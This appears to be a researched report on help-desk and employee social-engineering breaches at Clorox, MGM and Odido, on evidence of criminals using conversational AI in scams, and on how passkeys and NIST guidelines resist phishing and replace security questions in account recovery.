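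Clorox alleges that the help desk had clear instructions, which the company says it updated by January 2023, according to The Record. Agents were to direct employees to MyID, a tool for verifying their identity and resetting their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, agents were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name.

Clorox claims that the agents did neither and gave out passwords with "no authentication questions asked". Its suit includes partial transcripts of three calls. *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, says the transcripts allegedly show staff resetting passwords without verifying who was calling. Clorox says the attack paralysed its corporate network, and the company is seeking about $380 million.

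Cognizant blames Clorox for Clorox's losses. It says Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed". TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists Clorox's claims, which include breach of contract, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. These are one side's allegations, and Clorox chose which parts of the calls to quote. But the calls were recorded, which is better evidence than memory, and a court can listen to the parts Clorox left out.

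The back-up check would have been weak even if the agents had followed the instructions. Colleagues usually know who someone's manager is, and outsiders can often find out, so asking for the manager's name might have stopped an unprepared impostor but probably not a prepared one. The dispute is about whether Cognizant applied the procedure, so a ruling for Clorox would not establish that the procedure was effective.

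### The call to MGM's technical help desk

MGM Resorts, the largest owner of casinos on the Las Vegas Strip, has said much less about the check that failed there. Insurance Journal's *MGM Hackers Waited for Days Before Issuing Their Ransom Demands* (2023) reports the company's estimate that intruders got in on the evening of 7 September 2023. Its chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, told an industry audience the following month that MGM had one call centre for ordinary computer problems and another for technical staff. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Corporate terrorism at its finest’* (2023) quotes him calling the second "the layer that got engineered". He did not say what its agents had asked the caller, so it is unclear whether they skipped a check or the caller passed one.

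A more colourful version spread when VX-Underground, a group that collects malicious software for research, posted that the attackers had found an employee on LinkedIn and defeated the company with a ten-minute phone call. Good Morning America (2023) carried the claim and noted that the authorities had not confirmed the group's account. Even if the call was that short, the intruders then spent several days moving through MGM's systems. Hornbuckle concluded that a company should be built so that getting into one part does not open the rest.

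MGM shut down some systems to protect its data, and the attackers shut down others. For four or five days, the phones, casino system and room-key system did not work at a company with 36,000 hotel rooms in Las Vegas. MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that the disruption had cut September's earnings by about $100 million, and that consultants, lawyers and other advisers had separately cost it less than $10 million. The company refused to pay a ransom and expected its insurance to cover the losses.

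The intruders also copied the names, addresses, birth dates and driving licence numbers of people who were customers before March 2019, and some Social Security and passport numbers. MGM said it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud.

Hornbuckle said that MGM had been rethinking how its technical call centre worked. Prosecutions have been slower. Computer Weekly's *Teen charged with Las Vegas casino cyber heist* reports that a teenage boy surrendered in Las Vegas in September 2025 and faces charges over the attacks on MGM and another casino company, Caesars. Investigators link both attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers who often pose as employees to deceive help desks.

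### An employee tricked into giving up a login

In February 2026, criminals got into Odido, the largest mobile phone company in the Netherlands, by calling an employee and persuading them to reveal a password, rather than getting a help desk to reset one.

A man posing as a member of Odido's IT department called the company's customer service staff. Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026) reports that the first call made the company suspicious and that it immediately warned employees about possible fraud. Another call succeeded a day later, on 6 February.

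Odido's staff signed in with a username, a password and a verification code, the kind of two-step check that many organisations are adopting in place of security questions. According to Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), the police say the caller used so much of Odido's internal vocabulary that the employee took him for a colleague. The employee typed the username and password into a fake copy of the company's sign-in page and passed on the code too, so the caller didn't need any personal information about the employee.

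The warning's failure is consistent with the results from Lisbon, where a third of the most strongly warned participants still gave away the secret. A company with a large customer service department can expect some staff not to have read a warning, or not to connect it with a friendly caller posing as a colleague, and the criminals needed to fool only one of them.

The pretext used against Odido gave the criminal group ShinyHunters the records of more than six million people, which the group published when Odido refused to pay. Odido's chief executive, Tisha van Lammeren, said that an internal investigation on the day of the attack had wrongly concluded that the intruders took no customer data, according to NL Times (2026). Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach* lists bank account numbers, birth dates, customer service notes, and passport and driving licence numbers among the published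 data. The Dutch police's *Odido added to Checkyourhack* warned customers that criminals could use the data to pose convincingly as Odido employees.

Dutch regulators, including the consumer authority ACM, are investigating whether Odido protected its customers' data well enough. The law firm Linklaters reports that two privacy organisations have announced a class action.

*UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that three criminal groups tricked T-Mobile employees into revealing their logins and broke into the American carrier's network more than 100 times in the second half of 2022. They used the access for SIM swapping, which means moving customers' phone numbers to other devices. The FCC's 2007 rules controlled what a carrier had to ask a caller who claimed to be a customer, so they were little help once a criminal could sign in as an employee.

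### What AI would have added

On 7 September 2026, the Dutch police released a reconstruction of the Odido call that included the caller's real voice, and asked the public to identify him. A voice expert had concluded that the voice was human, not AI-generated, according to Hart van Nederland's *Politie laat stem horen van verdachte achter grote hack bij Odido* (2026). Hart van Nederland reported later that month that police had arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man as a suspect in their ShinyHunters investigation. The report does not identify him as the caller.

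Troy Hunt, the security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, described the method as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page". The caller's skill also mattered, as he spoke good Dutch and knew the company's jargon. Krebs likewise describes members of Scattered Spider as having practised deceiving people for years, many since their early teens.

The Odido case is better evidence about AI than the other five. No software could have made the calls that deceived phone companies in 2006 and Apple in 2012, and automated callers were still slow and clumsy in 2023. By February 2026, criminals could buy convincing synthetic voices cheaply, but the people who attacked Odido used a human caller. Drawing partly on his reporting on hacking groups, Whittaker (2026) writes more broadly in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's data* that the top voice phishers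 do not use AI, though it might help less able criminals get started.

Cost probably explains part of this. Figueiredo and colleagues got the price of an automated call down to about 40 cents, which matters a great deal to a criminal calling thousands of households but hardly at all to one who needs a single successful call to a company that stands to lose $100 million. The second criminal will pay for the most persuasive caller he can find, and the experiments have not shown that software is more persuasive than an expert.

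Skilled callers are scarce, however, so AI could be useful even against large companies. Dutch police suspect that local criminals took part in the attack on Odido, according to The Record's *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice*. If a foreign group needed a Dutch speaker to make the call, software that speaks fluent Dutch would remove that obstacle. It would not by itself supply the internal vocabulary that convinced the employee. Using software would also avoid the risk that the company records a human caller's voice and somebody recognises it.

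The cases give much less support to the fear that chatbots will coax security answers out of account owners. Kernell found Palin's answers in public sources, the impostor who called AT&T already had part of Perkins's Social Security number, and Honan's hackers got his card digits through Amazon. None of them had to talk to the account owner. If Clorox's allegations are true, the caller in that case needed no personal facts, and at Odido such facts would not have given access to the system.

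But these cases became famous because the victims were prominent or the losses enormous. A pensioner who mentions her first school to a friendly stranger and a month later loses £300 would be unlikely to connect the two events, and the case would not reach court. If thieves are already using elicitation to get into small accounts, the evidence is more likely to be in their own records than in their victims' complaints.

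## Evidence that criminals use conversational AI

Court records overrepresent cases with famous victims and large losses, so evidence about everyday crime has to come from other sources. The best witnesses are people who have worked inside scam operations, because they know which tools they used. Victims' complaints to the police and banks' reports of suspicious payments usually describe only the result. Companies that sell fraud detection also publish figures, but they have a commercial incentive to publish alarming ones.

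### Interviews with scam workers

Alongside their week-long texting trial, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Criminal syndicates run many of these operations from compounds where trafficked people work under threat of violence. The interviewees were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in other roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part.

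The interviews covered AI from late 2024. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, and 30 described instructions to reach it through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Operators usually copied text in and out of ChatGPT by hand. They used it to polish their drafts, translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and suggest replies to victims' messages.

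Fewer than 35% of the 34 reported more automated methods, such as software that wrote opening messages or drafted replies to several victims at once. Nobody described software that ran a whole scam or the entire weeks-long effort to win a victim's trust, though the researchers did see growing automation of the early stages. Usually, then, a person held the conversation with a model's help. That removes much of the language barrier, but the syndicate still needs workers to run the chats, and each worker manages dozens at once.

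Gressel and colleagues also say that 87% of scam labour consists of systematic conversation that software could readily take over. This figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by its human resources staff. About 260 of them looked for victims and won their trust, while the rest managed the operation, laundered money or persuaded victims to invest. The figure does not measure how much of this work software already does.

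The finding about ChatGPT is stronger, but the 34 insiders were not a random sample, and several may have worked in the same compound, so their unanimous answers do not give a rate for the whole industry. Had the sample been random, those answers would imply that at least 92% of insiders used ChatGPT. For safety, the interviewers took notes instead of recording, so outsiders cannot check what people said. Still, trafficking survivors have little obvious reason to invent a story about translation software.

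The larger problem is that these insiders worked on a different crime. Victims of romance-baiting send their money to a fake investment platform themselves, so the criminals do not have to pass a bank's security questions. One trafficking victim said operators did have to learn a target's city, family background and hobbies in the first few conversations. Some of those facts resemble security answers, but the team used them to decide whether the target was worth pursuing.

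### What AI developers can see

OpenAI can check part of this account because its servers processed whatever the operators pasted into ChatGPT. A developer's report that it has caught criminals using its model can be direct evidence, since the developer may have records of the conversations.

Any such count would be a minimum, however. A request to translate a friendly message looks the same whoever makes it, and a VPN hides that it comes from a scam compound. Developers also cannot monitor models that criminals run on their own computers. Gressel and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in August 2025 that syndicates were using commercial models to support scam conversations.

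### AI in complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints from the public in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3%).

The FBI applies the AI label to a complaint when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count would therefore include a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if people had written every message, but miss one from someone who spent weeks talking to a chatbot without realising it.

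| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | 1,204 | 1.8% |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% |
| SIM swapping | 971 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |

Of the crime types the FBI lists, SIM swapping is the closest to account recovery, because the criminal usually deceives a phone company into moving the victim's number. Only 14 complaints about it mentioned AI, with losses of about $13,000. But victims don't hear the criminal's call to the phone company, so they cannot say whether a machine made it. The breakdown is also incomplete, since the listed types account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

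Investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI involved $632 million in losses, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment fraud. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone cannot show this, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases.

The interviews make the FBI's conclusion more plausible. Cryptocurrency schemes made up 61,559 of the investment complaints, and the FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia carry out most such scams using forced labour. If workers in many compounds use ChatGPT every day, as Gressel's interviewees did, AI probably helped to write messages in far more than 6% of investment cases.

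People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI. Criminals may use AI on them less, or older people may be less likely to notice or report it. They still accounted for 39% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can yet say whether these complaints are rising.

Larger estimates often start from the same FBI count. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, and the group also estimated that online crime as a whole cost about seven times what people reported to the FBI. The $6.3 billion therefore appears to be the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting,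 so it would carry over any mistakes in that figure about which cases involved AI.

### How criminals take over bank accounts

Security answers would matter most in account takeover, but the FBI does not say how many of these cases involved AI. Its annual report lists about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for 2025. An FBI alert from that November, *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), had already counted more than 5,100 complaints but only $262 million in losses. The FBI notes that its classifications and loss figures can change as investigations proceed, so neither total is exact.

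According to the alert, the thief usually poses as bank staff or uses a fake website to get the owner to hand over a password and often a one-time code, then signs in, resets the password and quickly moves the money. Owners who would never tell a stranger their password may tell someone they believe is protecting them from fraud.

The alert mentions security questions only in its advice to the public. It warns that people who post a pet's name, their schools or details about relatives on social media may be giving scammers the answers. It does not mention AI. It describes how thefts could happen but does not give the number of accounts that criminals opened this way.

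### What banks report

American banks must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) said that banks had sent it more reports of suspected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) since 2023, but it did not say how many. Most of the evidence concerned forged identity documents, and some criminals had used suspected AI forgeries to open accounts and launder money through them.

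The evidence in FinCEN's alert concerns identity proofing. The banks inferred the use of AI from the documents and from customers' behaviour, and FinCEN reported their suspicions in general terms. On the use of AI in conversation, FinCEN mostly offers a warning that criminals "may" use it to deceive banks' customers and employees, though it also mentions reports of impostors posing as company executives.

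In September 2026, FinCEN published a much larger analysis of investment scams, covering 33,904 bank reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025 and about $12.7 billion in suspected scam-related transactions. The accompanying announcement attributes the scams to criminals who exploit "emerging technologies" but gives no figure for AI. Because the analysis counts suspected scams, it shows the size of the business in which Gressel's interviewees worked but not how much of that business depends on software.

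*Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, says that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards, published a forward-looking report on AI and deepfakes in December 2025. Such a forecast can help banks prepare, but it is not evidence of what criminals have already done.

### TransUnion's high-risk calls

Help desks and call centres are the natural place to look for automated impostors, but the companies that publish figures about them also sell fraud protection. TransUnion's *When 'Verified' Isn't Safe*, a 2026 guide that promotes the company's caller checks, reports that 6.8% of calls to US call centres were high-risk in 2025. It describes this as a 13% increase on 2024, which is a relative rise from about 6.0%.

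TransUnion does not define "high-risk" in the guide. The warning signs it lists mostly concern the phone number, such as whether someone has recently reassigned it, forwarded it or moved it to another device. These signs justify a closer look at a call, but a genuine customer who has just changed phones might trigger them too. None of them indicates whether the caller is a person or a program.

Most high-risk calls are probably not fraudulent. Pindrop, the voice-recognition company, counted one fraudulent call in every 1,199 in 2021. TransUnion rated about one call in 15 as high-risk, roughly 80 times Pindrop's rate. The two companies' data come from different call centres and years, but fraud is unlikely to have grown that much in four years.

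The guide also lists AI-driven interaction among the main changes in phone fraud over the previous 18 months, but doesn't estimate how many callers use it. In its survey, 79% of US business leaders reported an increase in the use of stolen personal information to pass KBA. This figure reflects what managers believe, and they were describing stolen data, not AI. Staff who hear a correct answer can't easily tell whether the caller bought it or got the customer to say it.

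### Why an elicited answer is hard to trace

None of these interviews, complaint figures, alerts or surveys documents a case in which software got someone to reveal a security answer and a criminal then used it to recover that person's account. Such a case would be hard to prove even if it had happened.

To show that a criminal used conversational AI to get past a security question, an investigator would need the conversation, some sign that software wrote one side of it, and the organisation's record of the account recovery. The messages are on the victim's phone or a messaging service, the AI developer may have a record of what its model wrote, and the bank has a log showing that somebody gave the right answer. Greig (2026) notes in *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* that financial institutions typically saw only one phase of the scams that FinCEN studied.

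A bank's log doesn't show whether a criminal used AI to get a security answer from the customer, guessed it, bought it or knew it as the customer's former spouse. Forged documents are easier to investigate because the bank keeps a copy. FinCEN says that banks often discover AI-made documents by re-examining account-opening files, but those files hold no record of a conversation on the customer's own phone.

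The account owner is unlikely to connect the conversation with the theft, and even if she does, she may not know she was talking to software. If she complains to the FBI, the FBI files her complaint under a single crime type, perhaps romance fraud or identity theft, and the published totals do not show how the thief passed the bank's check.

The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that these thefts do not happen. A better reason to think they are uncommon is that criminals who have a victim's trust can get more than the answer to a security question. In the scam compounds, they persuade people to transfer their savings. In the takeovers that the FBI describes, they ask for the password and the code. Getting a security answer would be most useful when the victim would refuse both requests and the organisation still accepts the answer by itself.

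## How phishing-resistant sign-in works

The account takeovers described in the FBI's alert depend on the owner giving away her password, often along with a one-time code. With phishing-resistant authentication, she has no secret to give an impostor. For most customers this means a passkey, a cryptographic key that is stored on one device or synced across several and works only on the site it was created for.

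### Creating and using a passkey

A passkey consists of two related keys. The private key can sign a message, producing a string of digits that depends on both the key and the message. The public key can check a signature but cannot produce one, and nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. A bank that holds the public key can therefore recognise its customer's signature but cannot forge it.

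Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe the process, which starts with a one-time set-up:

1. The bank's site sends the customer's phone its address and a random value.
2. She approves the request with her fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone generates a new pair of keys for that address.
3. The phone keeps the private key and sends the public key to the bank, which stores it with her account.

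Each time she signs in:

1. The bank's site sends a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the phone, along with the address of the site that is actually open.
3. The phone looks for a passkey belonging to that address. If it finds none, it signs nothing.
4. She unlocks the passkey in the same way as she unlocks her phone.
5. The phone signs the challenge and sends the signature to the bank, which checks it with the public key.

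In simplified notation, the phone computes

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, address)

and the bank lets her in only if

Check(public key, signature, challenge, address) = true

A thief cannot reuse a recorded signature because the challenge changes every time. The signature also depends on the site's address, so one made for another site will not work at the bank.

Guessing the key is also impractical. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the NIST rules for signing in to US government services, requires keys with a strength of at least 112 bits. Breaking a key of that strength takes about as much work as trying 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) possibilities, compared with one million for a six-digit code.

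A passkey also limits the damage when someone steals a site's database. Unlike the security answers stolen from the dating site, the public keys in the database would not let a thief sign in anywhere.

### What a caller could get her to say

If the customer follows a link to a lookalike site, the phone does not sign. Bhardwaj and Sastry give the example of g00gle.com, with zeros in place of the letter o. Even if the customer is fooled, the browser passes on the site's true address, and the phone has no passkey for it.

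A caller can't get the private key by asking the account holder for it, because she has never seen it. She could tell him the PIN, but it only unlocks a key on a phone that he doesn't have. Neither approach works, whether the caller is a person or a program, and however patient the caller is.

| Method | What she could tell a caller | How long he could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | Until she changes it |
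| Security answer | The answer | Indefinitely, if it is a fact about her life |
| Code by text message | The code | Usually a few minutes |
| Code from an app | The code | Usually about a minute |
| Passkey | At most, the PIN for her device | Not at all without the device or a copy of the key |

A verification code that expires quickly stops someone who finds an old code, but not a caller who asks the victim for a new one and types it in during the call. Criminals got past Odido's verification codes in roughly this way. If a passkey had been the only way to sign in, the fake sign-in page would have had nothing to collect, however convincing the caller was.

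Fingerprints and faces are not secrets either, since anyone can photograph a face. Temoshok and colleagues therefore allow them only with a physical device the user holds. They forbid voice comparison, the method Pindrop sells, altogether.

### NIST's definition of phishing resistance

Temoshok and colleagues define a sign-in method as phishing-resistant if it can keep secrets, and valid responses such as codes, from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. The definition applies whether that person reached the impostor through a phone call, an email or a search result.

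Under this definition, training staff to spot fakes does not make a password phishing-resistant. This standard is sensible because warnings often failed in the Lisbon trial.

The definition also rules out all codes that people type by hand, whether from a text message or an app. These codes are not tied to the connection on which the user enters them, so an impostor can pass them on to the real site.

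NIST accepts two ways of making that tie. With channel binding, the user's device signs details of its own encrypted connection to the site, so the signature can't be used on anyone else's connection. The smart cards that US government staff carry work this way. With name binding, the device ties its response to the site's verified address, as passkeys do. NIST considers channel binding more secure because it still works if an attacker gets a false certificate for the site's address.

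The guidelines set three levels of assurance. The lowest accepts a single check, such as a password. The middle level requires two, and a passkey can meet that requirement by itself because the user needs both the device and the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks it. Services at this level must offer a phishing-resistant option, but members of the public don't have to choose it. The highest level requires phishing resistance and a key that cannot leave the device.

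NIST classifies codes sent over the phone network as "restricted". Services may still use them, but must offer an alternative, explain the risk to users and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them. NIST still allows them because some public services need them. Private companies can follow the guidelines voluntarily.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays on the device that generated it, such as a laptop or a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone). In *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, Büttner and Gruschka (2025) consider it nearly impossible to steal the passkey's private key when secure hardware protects it. But an owner who loses the device also loses the passkey, and needs a spare or another way to get back into the account. Security keys also cost from $30 to more than $100 each.

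Büttner and Gruschka say that fear of losing the device kept both companies and users from adopting the original design. The industry responded with synced passkeys, which a provider such as Apple or Google copies in encrypted form to the owner's other devices. Someone who loses a phone, for example, still has the key on a tablet.

Copying makes the key easier to lose control of, and Büttner and Gruschka rank passkeys by how far they can travel:

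- A device-bound passkey never leaves its device.
- A synced passkey reaches all the owner's devices, so it can't stay inside one device's secure hardware, and malicious software has a better chance of stealing it.
- A shared passkey reaches other people. The owner has to assume that she cannot take it back, because the recipient may have copied it.
- An exported passkey sits in an ordinary file, which anyone who obtains the file may be able to use unless the owner has encrypted it.

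A user can't read her passkey to a caller, but Büttner and Gruschka warn that an attacker might trick her into sharing it with an account he controls. Some providers allow sharing only between devices that are close together, which would stop a stranger on the phone.

Earlier rules treated copying a key as a fault, so synced passkeys did not fit easily into them. NIST (2025) lists synced passkeys among the main changes in the July 2025 revision. They now qualify for the middle level of assurance, but not the highest, because they can leave the device. The provider must encrypt the stored keys and protect access to them with two-factor sign-in or its equivalent.

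Temoshok and colleagues are more lenient with the public than with government staff, who must keep work keys in approved stores that their agency controls. They advise public services against rejecting a passkey because the owner has synced it or because the device cannot prove who made it. They reason that people whose passkeys are rejected would probably switch to something easier to phish, such as a code by text message. This seems right for a tax or benefits site, where people who couldn't use a synced passkey would rarely buy a $30 security key instead.

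### Who uses passkeys

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in active use, though one person may have dozens. For *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026), Sapio Research surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries online in April 2026. Three-quarters had enabled a passkey on at least one account. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announcement adds that 49% use passkeys regularly when they are available. The survey included only people who regularly sign in to websites or apps, so it left out many of those who have the most trouble with online accounts.

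Records of actual sign-ins give lower figures. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) uses confidential data from nine members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok, covering one to three years of offering passkeys. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on the password manager Dashlane's analysis of millions of passkey sign-ins by its users between July 2025 and June 2026.

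| What was counted | Share | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with at least one passkey | 75% | Survey, 2026 |
| Dashlane users storing at least one passkey | 57% | Dashlane, 2026 |
| Accounts with a passkey | 36% | Nine companies, 2025 |
| Sign-ins using a passkey | 26% | Nine companies, 2025 |
| Sign-ins using a passkey at Google | 28% | Dashlane, 2025–26 |
| Sign-ins using a passkey at PayPal | 18% | Dashlane, 2025–26 |
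| Sign-ins using a passkey at Amazon | 17% | Dashlane, 2025–26 |
| Sign-ins using a passkey at eBay | 8% | Dashlane, 2025–26 |

The figures are compatible because someone with one passkey and fifty passwords counts in the first row but adds little to the later ones. Dashlane's users probably pay more attention to their passwords than most people do, which would push its figures up. But some of them may keep other passkeys with Apple or Google, where Dashlane can't count them.

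Dashlane's users made 2.5 million passkey sign-ins a month in 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Making passkeys the default seems to increase use. Passwordless sign-ins at Microsoft rose by 120% after the company made passkeys the default for new accounts in May 2025, according to SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year; Google, Amazon lead in authentications*. Few companies require them, but LY Corporation has given Yahoo Japan users until spring 2027 to switch.

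Workplaces are adopting passkeys more slowly than their plans suggest. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 staff, 68% were deploying or piloting passkeys for employees. According to Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*, another survey found 93% of organisations on the path to adoption but only 13% using passkeys at scale. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* that 87% of the security professionals surveyed by Yubico and Okta, which both sell sign-in products, knew about passkeys, yet 43% still used passwords to sign in at work.

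### Does sign-in succeed more often?

In the *Passkey Index*, 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. The passkey rate is 30 percentage points higher, or nearly 50% higher in relative terms, though the FIDO Alliance describes it as 30% higher. Passkey sign-ins took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 seconds for traditional two-step methods.

The speed difference is plausible because a fingerprint takes less time than waiting for a text message and copying a code. The success rates are harder to interpret. People who have set up a passkey are usually on their own device, while the other group may include people who have forgotten their password and thieves trying stolen ones, who should fail. The other methods also include signing in through a Google or Apple account, and some of those users may have used a passkey there. The nine companies belong to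 a group that promotes passkeys, and the published averages do not show how much the companies' results varied.

Success rates for the older methods depend on who uses them. Codes sent by text message, for example, worked about half as often in Google's 2018 sample of account recoveries as in its 2013 data. A fairer test would randomly assign similar users to passkeys or codes. Until someone publishes one, the 93% success rate is good evidence that passkeys work reliably for people who have them, but weaker evidence of how much they would help everyone else.

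The companies also reported up to 81% fewer help-desk incidents about signing in. That is the best result rather than a typical one, but even half that reduction would matter, because agents who handle fewer genuine resets have more time to check each caller.

### Weaker ways in

*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews the published attacks on passkeys, adds new ones and builds two of them. It concludes that passkeys are largely phishing-resistant. To defeat the passkey itself, an attacker had to control the victim's device or be physically close to it, so a caller in another country could not do it through deception alone. The attacks that the paper rated easy bypassed the passkey by getting the victim to use a password that the site still accepted.

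Most sites still accept a password. Bhardwaj and Sastry used software to open the 100,000 most popular websites in a browser and check for 43 signs of passkey support. More popular sites were much more likely to offer passkeys, mostly as an addition to passwords, and many offered them only indirectly, through sign-in with an account at a company such as Google. The study did not measure which sign-in methods users choose.

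In the notation that Wang and colleagues used for account recovery, with X for the account, P for the password and K for the passkey, a site that accepts either method has two rules, X ⇐ P and X ⇐ K. A thief who has the password can open the account without the passkey. If the site requires both, the rule is X ⇐ P ∧ K, and a stolen password is not enough.

Adding a passkey while keeping the password still helps a little. Someone who normally signs in with a fingerprint may be surprised when a page asks for a password, and since she rarely types it, she can choose one too long to remember. But the full benefit comes only when the site switches off the password, as Dashlane recommends. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, told Biometric Update that passkeys give full protection only when organisations deploy them comprehensively.

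Berladskyy and Aßmuth point out that if an account still accepts a password, an intruder who signs in with a stolen one may register their own passkey, and changing the password does not remove that passkey. After a break-in, the owner therefore needs to check the account's passkeys and delete any they don't recognise. Sites can help by telling the owner whenever someone adds one.

### Infected devices and stolen sessions

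Passkeys are less secure if the owner's device is compromised. Malicious software on a phone or laptop may be able to copy a synced key from memory. It can't easily copy a key held in secure hardware, but it may misuse that key while the owner is signing in. Getting the software onto the device takes more work than asking for a code, but criminals can also trick people into installing it, as the app installations in the week-long texting trial suggest.

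Other thieves wait until the sign-in is over. A website usually gives the browser a token showing that the user has signed in, so that she doesn't have to do it again on every page. Someone who steals the token can take over the session without the passkey. A bank can reduce the harm by ending sessions quickly and asking for the passkey again before a large payment or a change of phone number.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth tested which attacks are possible. Their results suggest which ones attackers would turn to as passkeys spread, but don't measure how often criminals use them or how many have already switched.

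### The account behind the synced keys

A synced passkey is only as safe as the account that syncs it. Büttner and Gruschka conclude that its security depends mainly on the provider, and cite the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass as evidence that such companies get hacked. Attackers can also target the provider's customers. One account may hold the passkeys for a person's bank, email and employer, so a thief who gets into it can gain far more than from any single password.

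Providers protect these accounts to different degrees. Google asks for a separate PIN, or the screen lock of an Android device that already holds the keys, before copying them to a new device. Büttner and Gruschka found that some other providers ask only for a master password, which opens both the account and the stored keys. Because a user can read a master password to a caller, these providers still rely on the kind of secret that passkeys were meant to remove, and that one secret protects all the stored keys.

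Temoshok and colleagues list recovery of the syncing account as a potential weakness. They suggest notifying the owner of any recovery, requiring two-factor sign-in before a new device can reach the keys, and registering more than one sign-in method in advance. They also suggest encrypting the keys with a secret that the provider doesn't know. An impostor who persuaded the provider's staff to reset the account would then get keys he couldn't read, but an owner who forgot the secret might not be able to read them either.

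## Account recovery without security questions

A user who loses her only passkey needs another way into her account, and an impostor who cannot phish the passkey can try the same recovery process. Services used to run this process cheaply with security questions. The US government has been trying to remove these questions since 2017, and people without phones, documents or internet access have borne much of the difficulty.

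### What NIST has ruled out

Until 2017, NIST accepted answers to security questions as a way to sign in to government services. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, a companion to the 2017 guidelines, explains that the agency withdrew them because they often rely on facts that are "private but not secret". People also give the same answers to several organisations, so a breach at one endangers their accounts at the others.

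Answers to security questions are also harder to store safely than passwords. A site can scramble a password irreversibly and compare the scrambled versions at each sign-in, but that works only if the user types exactly the same characters every time. People write "Central High" one year and "Central High School" the next, so sites often keep the answers in readable form, as the hacked dating site did.

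In an FAQ, NIST (2022) quotes the 2017 rule that answers to security questions do not "constitute an acceptable secret for digital authentication" and adds that services may not use them to reset passwords. The 2017 guidelines still allowed knowledge questions in identity proofing, but the final revision of July 2025 removed most of that allowance.

| Purpose | 2017 guidelines | July 2025 revision |
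|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Not acceptable | Not among the accepted methods |
| Account recovery | Not acceptable | Not among the four recognised methods |
| Verifying an applicant's identity | Allowed within limits, for weaker evidence only | Forbidden |
| Checking for fraud | Allowed as a supplement | Allowed |

NIST's 2017 volume on identity proofing required at least four questions, with at least four options each if they were multiple-choice, and allowed no more than three attempts. Applicants had to get every question right. Someone guessing on four questions with four options each would pass one attempt in 256, or about 1.2% of the time over three attempts. The volume also banned questions "for which the answers do not change", such as the make of a first car, and any fact that a stranger could look up, buy or get on the black market. This second ban nearly ruled out credit-file questions,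 because the criminals who misused Get Transcript had evidently found or bought the answers.

Services also had to verify an applicant against the strongest piece of evidence the applicant offered, such as a passport, and NIST accepted knowledge questions only for weaker evidence. NIST therefore concluded that the questions could never meet the verification requirement at the middle or highest level of assurance. It acknowledged that including a whole section on how to run the questions might suggest otherwise.

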